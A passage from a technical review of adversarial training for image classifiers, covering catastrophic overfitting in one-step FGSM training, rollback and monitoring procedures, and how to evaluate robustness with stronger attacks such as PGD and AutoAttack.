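Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, followed a similar run batch by batch, starting from the epoch before its collapse. The network stayed robust for the first 140 batches. Over the next 250, accuracy under PGD-10 fell to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose to about the same level for long and short steps, so the FGSM direction no longer gave an effective attack at any step length. Short steps became more harmful than long ones only after that. The most harmful step was about a fifth of the full length, or 1.6/255, because a new decision boundary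 had formed between the image and the point where the full step lands.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they attacked a collapsed network with FGSM at different budgets. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network resists changes of the size it trained on but fails on smaller ones.

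Even a network with a single layer of four filters can collapse, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed at a budget of 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't identify such a filter in deep networks.

### Why training does not undo it

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes the collapse as a movement of the weights that barely affects the training loss. Pan retrained a ResNet-18 with FGSM and saved the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The robustness of the averaged weights stayed at 44–46% throughout.

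Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current ones, rerunning the training attack at each point. For the pairs saved after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value along the line, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the collapsed end. On this account, the weights drift out of a region of high robust accuracy, and the training loss does not push them back.

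The loss may be less flat than the 7.5% change suggests. The training setup uses label smoothing of 0.4, which replaces each correct label with a mixture of all ten classes. In the usual form of label smoothing, even perfect predictions have a loss of about 1.44, and uniform guessing has a loss of 2.30. If Pan's measurement includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change in a loss of 1.9 is about a sixth of the range between those two values. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw the FGSM loss fall as their small network collapsed, which suggests that minimising the training loss can push a network towards collapse as well as fail to prevent it. Either way, continuing with the same attack is unlikely to repair the network.

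*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a pattern planted in the input triggers a particular response. The comparison is plausible because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, so the change can reveal that label. This would also explain how accuracy can be higher on attacked images than on unaltered ones. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. This loss could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

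### Limits in budget and step size

Two studies raised the budget on CIFAR-10 until one-step training collapsed. Both judged the final network, without early stopping.

| Study | Schedule | FGSM works up to | FGSM-RS works up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 30 epochs, learning rate rises and then falls | 6/255 | 9/255 (α = 1.25ε) |
| Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli | 200 epochs, learning rate cut at epochs 100 and 150 | 5/255 | 8/255 (α = ε) |

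The step size matters as well as the budget. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the budget at 8/255, trained with plain FGSM steps of different lengths, and tested the final networks with PGD-50-10.

| Step size | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 93.21% | 20.13% |
| 3/255 | 90.71% | 33.36% |
| 5/255 | 88.22% | 36.38% |
| 6/255 | 91.91% | 0.11% |
| 7/255 | 90.27% | 0.03% |
| 8/255 | 89.78% | 0.00% |

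Robust accuracy rises with the step size until training collapses, so the best step size is just below one that fails completely. A step of 7/255 did as well as FGSM-RS in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment with early stopping, but it collapsed here without early stopping.

For FGSM-RS, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found collapse when α/ε was above 1 at a budget of 8/255, and above 0.5 at 16/255. Both thresholds correspond to a step of 8/255. Plain FGSM failed at steps above 5/255, whether the step equalled the budget or the budget stayed at 8/255. In this set-up, the absolute length of the step predicts collapse better than its ratio to the budget.

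The limit of α/ε = 1 seems to contradict Wong and colleagues, who got their best one-step result at 1.25 and saw collapse at 2. The training schedule most likely explains the difference. Wong and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, or about 11,700 weight updates with batches of 128 images, and lowered the learning rate throughout the second half. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli made about 39,200 updates and kept the learning rate at its highest value for the first 100 epochs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the shorter schedule can act as hidden early stopping, ending the run before it can collapse.

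Neither study changed the schedule alone, so other differences may contribute. But many of the ten runs by Chen and colleagues with a step of 1.25ε failed. It is safer to use 1.25ε only for short training at ε = 8/255, and to start with a step of ε or less for longer training or larger ε.

The limits also depend on the data. On SVHN, FGSM-RS scored 0.00% at 8/255, although it works at that budget on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, FGSM-RS at 6/255 collapsed after only about three epochs.

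### Two steps and "free" training

A second step delays the collapse but doesn't rule it out. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained the following networks on CIFAR-10 with five seeds each and no early stopping. GradAlign, their own remedy, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the FGSM training loss. The compute figures come from counting passes, except for GradAlign's, which they measured.

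| Training method | Cost relative to FGSM | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.02% ± 0.04 | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 1 | 45.10% ± 0.56 | 0.00% |
| "Free" training, 8 repeats per batch | 1.6 | 45.90% ± 0.98 | 0.00% |
| PGD-2, steps of ε/2 | 1.5 | 48.43% ± 0.40 | 9.92% ± 14.00 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 3 | 47.58% ± 0.24 | 28.88% ± 0.70 |
| PGD-10, steps of ε/5 | 5.5 | 50.04% ± 0.79 | 33.24% ± 0.52 |

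At 8/255, two-step training was stable and came within 1.6 points of ten-step training. At 16/255, it averaged 9.92%, but the runs differed widely. Two networks at about 25% and three at zero would give almost exactly this average and spread. The runs also differed widely on SVHN at 12/255, where two-step training averaged 14.30% with a standard deviation of 13 points.

"Free" training uses a step size equal to the whole perturbation budget, which helps explain why it also fails at 16/255. On SVHN at 12/255, all five networks trained this way ended up giving every image the same label.

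### What to log and when to roll back

A check once per epoch detects a collapse but gives almost no warning. An epoch of CIFAR-10 has about 390 batches of 128 images, and in runs that Pan recorded closely, robust accuracy fell within 75 batches. The warning sign was a drop in the cosine between the direction of the training attack and that of a PGD attack, from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches.

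Teymourian and colleagues propose PertAlign, a signal that takes less computation. It is the cosine between the pixel gradient at the start of the attack step and the pixel gradient at the attacked image. The attack already computes the first gradient, and the backward pass for the weight update gives the second if it is extended by one layer to reach the pixels. In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign started to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Gradient alignment started to fall at the same time, but measuring it takes extra gradient computations.

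The following procedure combines these signals for one-step or two-step training.

1. At every batch, log PertAlign, the training loss and accuracy on the attacked images. A sustained fall in PertAlign to about half its recent average is a reasonable trigger for an immediate PGD check.
2. Every 100 batches, run PGD-10 on a fixed set of 128 images. This adds about 5% to the computation of one-step training. Wong and colleagues used training images for such a check, which works because robustness collapses on those images too.
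3. After every epoch, run PGD-10 on at least 1,000 held-out images, and save both the weights and their running average. On CIFAR-10, this adds about 10% to the computation.
4. If held-out accuracy under PGD-10 is more than 8 points below its best value so far, stop and go back to weights saved before the fall.
5. Before resuming, shorten the step, add a second one or use another remedy. The same attack with the same settings may well collapse again.

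The 8-point threshold comes from Pan. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy was never more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first bad epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below. The gap is narrow, so a slightly higher threshold can miss a collapse. In one run, a threshold of 8 detected the collapse and the network finished at 50.61% under AutoAttack, while a threshold of 10 missed the first bad epoch and the network finished at 7.94%. These values come from one training method on CIFAR-10, so people working on other projects should check how much accuracy varies in their own healthy runs.

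The attack used to check for collapse has to be strong enough to reveal it. During the collapse, Pan found that accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86% while PGD-10 broke the network. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy isn't a reliable warning either, since runs that haven't collapsed can have gaps of 15 points. A sudden rise in accuracy on unaltered images is a useful hint, but the final accuracy on those images can look normal.

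Choosing the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy can hide a collapse from readers who see only the final results. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, plain FGSM scores 37.28% ± 0.30 under AutoAttack, which looks stable, but all three of Pan's runs with the same recipe collapsed at epochs 19 to 21. This selection rule can also pick a collapsed network. ELLE, a method that penalises non-linearity in the loss, scored 50.74% ± 3.46 under PGD-10 but 32.46% ± 25.27 under AutoAttack. Two networks at about 47% and one at about 3% would fit the AutoAttack figures.

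Held-out PGD-10 accuracy can stay high even when a network has collapsed. One of Pan's networks kept 59.2% on the held-out images until the end of training but scored only 25.6% on test images under PGD-50. Pan thinks the network had memorised the validation data, which would be strange because it never trained on those images. The validation attack also used ten steps and the test attack fifty, so a longer validation attack might have revealed the problem. The network's 92.6% accuracy on unaltered images was a warning sign, since Pan's healthy networks scored only about 80%.

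### Going back to averaged weights

Pan automates the rollback by replacing the current weights with their running average whenever accuracy under PGD-10 falls by more than 8 points. It waits at least three epochs between resets and allows at most five. Resetting one run at a fixed epoch worked nearly as well (49.99% compared with 50.61%), so most of the recovery comes from the averaged weights. However, a fixed reset requires knowing in advance when the collapse will happen.

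Averaging the weights slows the drift but doesn't always stop it. In 4 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark, the averaged weights collapsed too, 6 to 24 epochs later. With plain FGSM training, the average drifts along with the weights, and resetting to it gave only 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack. Anyone testing averaged weights should first recompute the batch-normalisation statistics, because Pan found that outdated ones reduced accuracy to chance.

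Resetting only part of the network doesn't work well. Pan restored the layers that accounted for most of the weight change in one collapse, and accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

### Remedies that change the attack or the loss

Shortening the step adds no computation and is the easiest remedy to try, but it trains the network less against changes near the edge of the budget. Early stopping also adds little computation, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images a lot. The best plain FGSM checkpoints in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's runs had 41.19% robust accuracy and 69.21% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 43.57% and 86.35% for FGSM-RS. At larger budgets, early stopping also leaves robust accuracy well below that of PGD training. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.24% with early-stopped FGSM-RS and 30.65% with PGD-10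 training.

Training with two PGD steps takes 50% more compute than training with one. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, two steps are a strong choice because they need no new loss term and did slightly better than GradAlign with half the compute.

GradAlign adds λ(1 − gradient alignment) to the training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It prevented collapse at every budget up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs. Values of λ from 0.25 to 4 gave similar results at 16/255. Penalising the length of the gradient instead of changes in its direction worked at 8/255 but was unstable at 16/255, where robust accuracy was 13.64% ± 11.2.

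Training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as with FGSM because it has to differentiate through a gradient. By the K + 1 rule, five-step PGD would take the same amount of computation. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, Pan and Yao measured 35,944 seconds for GradAlign and 28,573 for multi-step PGD, which was also more robust.

N-FGSM, the method by de Jorge and colleagues, uses stronger starting noise. It took about a third as long as GradAlign on CIFAR-10 and had nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack (47.77% compared with 47.99%). Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli got a similar benefit just by removing the clip from FGSM-RS. This raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.57% to 47.56%, compared with 50.14% for PGD-10, and raised the largest budget without collapse from 8/255 to 11/255. The noise has to be present both when the attack computes the gradient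 and in the final change to the image, since training failed when they removed it from either.

N-FGSM can still fail on unfamiliar data. Teymourian and colleagues found that a model trained with it on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, had 74.86% accuracy on unaltered images but only 1.90% under AutoAttack.

### Step sizes that adapt during training

Some methods choose a step size for each image. ATAS (Huang et al., 2022) bases it on the size of the gradient. SSAT (Kim, Lee and Lee) tries several lengths along the FGSM direction and uses the shortest one that makes the network misclassify the image. This directly targets the dip in the loss, but in Pan and Yao's benchmark, SSAT's accuracy was 52.40% under PGD-10 and 38.33% under AutoAttack.

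An attack that adjusts the size of its perturbation to each image can also become too weak. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with one iteration of DeepFool, which estimates the smallest perturbation needed to cross the decision boundary. At 8/255, the perturbations shrank during training, and robust accuracy fell to zero over about 30 epochs. No new boundary formed between the image and the attacked point, so this collapse differs from the one seen with FGSM.

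SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, sets a common upper limit for the step size from the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the start, p its signs, and g′ the gradient after a step of α. If the loss is quadratic and peaks along this direction, the best step is

α* = α / (1 − r), where r = Σ pᵢg′ᵢ / Σ |gᵢ|

If the gradient doesn't change, r is 1 and the formula puts no limit on the step. The more the loss bends downwards, the lower r becomes and the shorter the step.

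For the bent version of the two-pixel loss, the gradient is (0.05, −0.40) at the start and (0.05, 0.40) after a step of 8. This gives r = −0.35/0.45 = −0.78 and α* = 8/1.78 = 4.5. A step of 4.5 reaches a loss of 1.21, while the full step of 8 reaches only 0.60. The shorter step therefore keeps the attack out of the dip and gives training a harder example.

In practice, SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02, smooths r over earlier batches and caps the step at 2ε. For each pixel value, it then draws a random step between zero and that limit. The method reuses gradients that training already computes, so it takes about as much compute as FGSM-RS.

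On CIFAR-10, the limit stayed at its cap for nearly the whole run, so the adaptation can have contributed little there. It mattered more on PathMNIST, where removing it lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. The full method reached 35.54% under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, and 18.56% on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, where N-FGSM reached 15.52%. Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings on every dataset, so SORA is a good candidate for datasets where nobody has tuned one-step training.

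### How close one-step training now comes

The strongest recent one-step methods also penalise differences between the network's outputs on unaltered and attacked images. Pan combines the automatic reset with two such penalties, one computed for each image separately and the other over a whole batch, as in NuAT. The table adds Pan's results to those of Pan and Yao, and gives accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255.

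| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Training time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 0.5 hours |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 0.5 hours |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 1.6 hours |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 0.7 hours |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 0.8 hours |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 1.05 hours |
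| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 2.0 hours |

The best one-step result is level with multi-step PGD on CIFAR-10 and slightly ahead on the other two datasets. For a fair comparison, multi-step PGD must also use weight averaging, because every one-step method in the benchmark does. Without it, multi-step PGD scores only 44.33% on CIFAR-10, which would make the one-step methods look much better than they are. Pan and Yao don't state how many steps their multi-step attack takes, so the table doesn't strictly compare one step with ten.

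Pan's lead on the harder datasets depends on tuning the penalty strength. With the value that worked on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan found better values through small sweeps and reported their results as AutoAttack scores. If Pan used those scores to choose the values, the 0.25-point lead over multi-step PGD on CIFAR-100 is probably slightly too high.

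The reset matters mainly on CIFAR-10, where two of four runs collapsed without it and none of four collapsed with it. Even if the true collapse rate with the reset were 53%, though, four runs in a row would avoid collapse about 5% of the time. LIET is simpler and faster, and stays close to multi-step PGD on the two harder datasets as well. This comparison doesn't include SORA, and Teymourian and colleagues didn't test LIET.

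These close results are all at 8/255 on small images. At 16/255, GradAlign was more than four points behind PGD-10 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs. FGSM-RS without clipping was seven points behind in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's runs, even though they selected its best checkpoint. At that budget, several shorter steps are still the safer choice unless a newer one-step method has been tested successfully on the same data and budget.

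## Testing the model with a stronger attack than it was trained on

A network is nearly always more accurate against the attack it was trained on than against a stronger one. The stronger attack is better at finding harmful changes to the inputs of any network, and training widens the gap because the network adapts to the changes that its training attack finds.

### An ordinary gap

The CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy against a 7-step PGD attack and 45.8% against a 20-step one, which is an ordinary gap. They tried other settings for the 20-step attack and found none that lowered accuracy much further. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a network that Mądry and colleagues had released, and measured 44.04% accuracy, compared with the 47.04% reported earlier.

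Gaps of this size are common. In the same tests, the accuracy under attack of Wong and colleagues' one-step network fell from 46.06% to 43.21%, and that of Shafahi and colleagues' "free" network fell from 46.19% to 41.47%. The original figures were too high, but all three networks are still fairly robust.

Gradient masking can produce a much larger gap. A CIFAR-10 network that Wang and Zhang trained with plain FGSM had 99.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under seven-step PGD. The 99.1% was already suspicious, because the network classified only 55.2% of unaltered images correctly. True robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy on unaltered images, since the attack is allowed to leave an image unaltered.

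### Networks that fail only against long attacks

Masking is sometimes harder to see. Xie and Yuille trained some of their ImageNet networks on mixed batches, which contained each image both unaltered and attacked, with equal weight in the loss. They tested at a budget of 16/255 with steps of 1/255.

| Training batches | Training steps | Unaltered images | 10 test steps | 100 test steps | 500 test steps | 2,000 test steps |
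|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked only | 5 | 67.0% | 54.0% | 40.7% | 37.5% | 35.9% |
| Attacked only | 10 | 66.0% | 53.6% | 41.1% | 38.0% | 36.8% |
| Mixed | 5 | 78.6% | 41.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mixed | 10 | 78.4% | 56.6% | 28.8% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| Mixed | 20 | 78.4% | 55.9% | 31.7% | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Mixed | 30 | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 26.6% | 20.9% |

The mixed network trained with five steps got 41.5% of images right under the ten-step test, but almost none under 100 steps. A ten-step test would also have misranked the networks trained with ten steps. The mixed network scores higher than the one trained only on attacked images, both under ten test steps and on unaltered images, but under 2,000 steps it scores 3.2% compared with 36.8%.

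Accuracy falls early partly because ten test steps of 1/255 are too few to cross the box, but that can't explain the losses after 100 steps. Between 100 and 2,000 steps, the ten-step network trained on attacked images lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the one trained on a mix of clean and attacked images lost 25.6. Xie and Yuille didn't examine the gradients, but this pattern fits masking: harmful changes exist for nearly every image, but an attack that follows the gradients needs a great many steps to find them.

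They found the same problem with logit pairing, which also trains on both versions of each image and penalizes differences between the network's raw output scores, or logits, on the two. With settings close to the original, including ten training steps, their network scored 38.1% under PGD-10 and 2.1% under PGD-2000.

They then changed the settings one at a time. With ten training steps, accuracy under PGD-2000 stayed between 0.7% and 3.3%, whatever the optimiser, learning rate, starting point or network size. Increasing the training steps from ten to thirty raised PGD-2000 accuracy from 3.3% to 23.0%, but raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 47.3% to 48.8%. The network with the highest PGD-10 accuracy, 50.2%, scored 0.8% under PGD-2000, so someone choosing settings by PGD-10 accuracy would have picked one of the worst networks against the stronger attack.

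### Batch normalisation as a likely cause

Xie and Yuille blame batch normalisation because they found that unaltered and attacked images produce clearly different means and variances. In a mixed batch, the layer uses one set of statistics for both, which may suit neither.

They tested this explanation by changing the normalisation while keeping the mixed training images. With thirty training steps, using separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image raised accuracy under PGD-2000 from 20.9% to 38.3%. Group normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image, raised it to 39.0%. Both are close to the 39.2% reached by training only on attacked images. With five training steps, separate layers raised accuracy from 0.0% to 31.2%. Unaltered images in the training set are therefore not harmful in themselves.

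Separate layers require choosing which set to use at test time, when nobody knows whether an image has been attacked. Using the set for attacked images on every image gives 64.4% accuracy on unaltered images. Group normalisation avoids this choice and gives 67.5%.

The problem also depends on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, training on mixed batches with ordinary batch normalisation produced robust ImageNet networks, and other researchers have had similar success on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Anyone who mixes batches at a larger budget should test the model with at least several hundred PGD steps.

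Even if accuracy levels off as the attack takes more steps, the result applies only to the kind of attack tested. Xie and Yuille's attack pushed each image towards a random wrong class. Wang and Zhang list results for a ResNet-152 that is probably the network Xie and Yuille trained with a thirty-step attack, since its accuracies match on unaltered images (62.3%) and under 10 and 100 attack steps (52.5% and 41.7%). When the 100-step attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 7.3%.

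### Weaknesses that more steps do not reveal

Some networks do well under long PGD attacks but fail when the attack maximises a different loss. A moderate example is a large CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues trained on extra data with MART, a method whose loss treats correctly and incorrectly classified images differently. Its accuracy was 71.08% under PGD-20 and 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks, which they also used in their step sweep. That set ran Auto-PGD on each of two losses with 100 steps and 5 restarts, and an attack aimed at each wrong class with 200 steps and 10 restarts. The network is still robust, but PGD-20 overstated its accuracy under attack by more than ten points.

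The loss used in the training attack can have a similar effect. Gowal and colleagues compared the usual cross-entropy loss with a margin loss, the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. The margin-trained network scored higher, 54.72% to 53.87%, under a 40-step test that also used the margin loss. It scored lower under the stronger attacks, 48.79% to 50.80%, so testing with the loss used in training had made the less robust network look better.

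Wang and Zhang's bilateral adversarial training is a much worse case. It changes the image and also moves part of the label's weight to wrong classes. The training attack takes one step from a random start towards the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. They trained their best CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 4/255, and the next table gives its accuracy at 8/255. Wang and Zhang ran the four PGD tests, and Croce and Hein ran the others on the released network.

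| Evaluation attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD-20, cross-entropy | 66.9% |
| PGD-100, cross-entropy | 63.7% |
| PGD-1000, cross-entropy | 61.4% |
| PGD-1000, margin loss | 59.3% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 69.62% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | 36.58% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | 29.73% |
| FAB, targeted | 29.10% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 66.77% |
| AutoAttack (all attacks combined) | 26.93% |

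Wang and Zhang tested their networks more thoroughly than many researchers do. Accuracy had nearly levelled off, with 900 extra steps lowering it by only 2.3 points, and using the margin loss made little difference. They also attacked a related network with images made on other networks, which can expose masking because it doesn't use the tested network's gradients. These attacks were weaker than direct ones, and they concluded that their networks had no masking problem.

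AutoAttack reduced the network's robust accuracy from the reported 63.7% to 26.93%, well below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was a weaker attack than plain PGD, which suggests that the change of loss mattered. But the run with the DLR loss also used restarts, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

### What AutoAttack runs

Cross-entropy can fail for a simple numerical reason. Its gradient at the pixels is

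Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ − (1 − p_y)∇z_y, summing over the wrong classes i

where zᵢ is the network's score for class i, pᵢ is the probability it assigns to that class, and y is the correct class. If the correct class leads by 200 in score, every other class has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The whole gradient is then zero and the attack doesn't move. A network could gain this protection by multiplying all its scores by a constant, which doesn't change a single decision.

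Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 40.22% under AutoAttack. Dividing the network's logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD much more effective.

Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids this problem:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong-class score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The loss is −8/16 = −0.5 for scores of 20, 12 and 4 when the first class is correct. Multiplying all three scores by ten gives −80/160, which is also −0.5. The loss becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest score.

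*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes zero gradients in two-class classifiers for voting data. These classifiers often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. A modified DLR loss solved the problem. The standard DLR loss wouldn't work because it needs a third class.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, in the order given by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models:

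1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, using 100 steps from one start.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, using 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. Targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest change that carries an image into each of those nine classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that sees only the network's output scores and tries up to 5,000 changes.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones. An image that survives all four takes at least 1,900 gradient steps and up to 5,000 further forward passes, so robust networks take the longest to test.

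When Croce and Hein tested 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and by more than ten points for 13. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most reliable component. It gave a lower accuracy than the published figure on 45 models, compared with 21 for the cross-entropy version. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while the cross-entropy version was 89 points behind on one model.

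### The tests in order

Running the attacks separately takes longer than going straight to AutoAttack, but it gives a better idea of what is wrong. All the tests should run the network in evaluation mode and use the same budget.

1. **Raise the number of steps until accuracy levels off.** Run PGD for 1,000 steps of ε/4 and record how many images have survived after 10, 20, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000. Count an image as a failure if the network misclassifies it at any step, even if a later step undoes the mistake.
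2. **Vary the step size.** Repeat with steps of ε/10 and 2ε, and keep the worst result for each image.
3. **Add restarts.** Run the best setting from five to ten random starts, attacking only the images that have survived so far.
4. **Change the loss.** Replace cross-entropy with DLR, then aim at each of the most likely wrong classes in turn.
5. **Run AutoAttack.** Use the standard version without changing its settings, on the full test set if possible.
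6. **Add a longer gradient-free attack.** Give Square Attack 10,000 tries and ten starts, twice the tries and ten times the starts it has inside AutoAttack.

The first test may not need all 1,000 steps. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack on an image once PGD returns to a point it has already visited. Since the step size is fixed, the attack would then repeat the same cycle, so stopping gives exactly the same robust accuracy. This removed about 90% of the steps on four of five ImageNet networks, but less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 networks. The shortcut works only for a deterministic network and an attack without momentum.

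A flat curve can also be misleading, because PGD may be stuck in a cycle. Doldo and colleagues' 1,000-step PGD results were within three points of the RobustBench figures on CIFAR-10 but differed from them by up to seven points on CIFAR-100.

The fourth test matters even for strong recent networks. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) compared losses for 100-step Auto-PGD. All networks in the table are WRN-28-10s at a budget of 8/255.

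| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 44.06% | 37.43% | 272 s |
| DLR | 68.23% | 39.59% | 32.52% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy at the start, then DLR | 67.44% | 38.94% | 31.40% | 275 s |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 38.81% | 31.28% | 1,938 s |

The cross-entropy attack overstated accuracy by three points on CIFAR-10 and by five or six on the other two datasets. The hybrid attack came within 0.2 points of the targeted one on all three datasets and took a seventh of the time on CIFAR-10, so it suits comparing checkpoints during development, with AutoAttack used for the final result.

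The last test found a serious weakness in a network whose outputs jump abruptly as the input changes. AutoAttack lowered the network's accuracy from the published 52.4% to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues then got 7.40% by running Square Attack from 30 starts. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

A gradient-free attack can also miss gradient masking, as it did with bilateral training. On MNIST, it can beat gradient attacks even on robust networks. Square Attack was the strongest single attack on nearly all of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, which still had 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. A gradient-free attack beating gradient attacks is therefore a reason to test further, but it doesn't prove that the network has failed.

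### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test for image classifiers. Some recent papers run it on a sample to save time, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* does with 1,024 images. If accuracy is near 50%, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The smaller sample can reveal a large failure but can't reliably rank networks one point apart.

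AutoAttack is less dependable for networks that have random components, have gradients that are zero by design, or run an optimisation during each prediction. RobustBench excludes all three kinds of network. Testing such networks requires an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for the specific defence. Ordinary adversarial training adds none of these features, but a preprocessing step added later might.

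*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) criticises attack comparisons that use different models, unequal amounts of computation or unverified code. Doldo and colleagues report that plain PGD often beats Auto-PGD, but their Auto-PGD run gave 69.35% robust accuracy on a network for which Croce and Hein got 61.74%. A gap this large suggests a fault in the set-up. Testers can catch such errors by first running their code on a public network with a known AutoAttack score.

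Researchers are also looking for better ways to combine attacks. *AttackBench* (2024) compares 20 gradient attacks under the same limit on queries to the network, and scores each by how close it comes to the best combined result of all 20. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) divides one query limit among several attacks, because different attacks succeed on different images. On the bilateral network, for example, the two strongest attacks individually left 29.73% and 29.10% of images correctly classified, while the full suite left 26.93%.

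Models trained with well-known methods still need these tests. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with an automated testing tool, cites a study that found gradient masking in TRADES at certain batch sizes, learning rates and penalty strengths. That study diagnosed the masking using FOSC, which measures how far an attack is from converging.

### Reading the results and deciding whether to retrain

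Some results suggest a fault in the test and others a fault in the network. The thresholds in this table are rules of thumb drawn from the cases above.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls by a few points up to 100 steps and then levels off, and AutoAttack lowers it by up to five more | Ordinary gap | Keep the network and report the AutoAttack figure |
| Accuracy is near zero by 100 steps | Collapse during training, or a training attack that was too weak | Retrain |
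| Accuracy falls by more than five points between 100 and 1,000 steps | Masking that delays the attack | Retrain with more steps, and check the normalisation if batches were mixed |
| A new loss or target lowers accuracy by more than ten points | Masking of the original loss | Compare the final figure with a standard recipe |
| Accuracy rises when the budget grows | The attack is failing | Repair the attack before judging the network |

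The last row holds because a larger box contains the smaller one, so a larger budget cannot raise true robust accuracy. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a violation of this rule with Auto-PGD on one of its networks. A related check is to raise the budget above half the pixel range, where an attack can turn every image the same grey. If accuracy stays well above chance, something is wrong with the attack.

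A network that loses a lot of accuracy under a stronger attack doesn't always need retraining. The MART network lost more than ten points but still scored 60.63%, above the 58.41% of Gowal and colleagues' smaller baseline with extra data, so its weights are fine to use with the corrected figure. The network from bilateral training, however, ended 17 points below an ordinary PGD-trained network, so retraining with the standard recipe would be better.

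If the network has to be retrained, the test that exposed the weakness helps decide what to change. If it was a longer attack, the first remedy is to train with more steps, which together should be long enough to cross the box. Gowal and colleagues warn that using fewer than seven steps often causes masking, although their own networks trained with two and four steps still scored almost 48% under the strong attacks. If it was an attack with a new loss, more steps with the old loss may not help, and it is safer to go back to plain cross-entropy training on attacked images. The retrained network then has to go through all the same tests.

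## When a stronger training attack does not help

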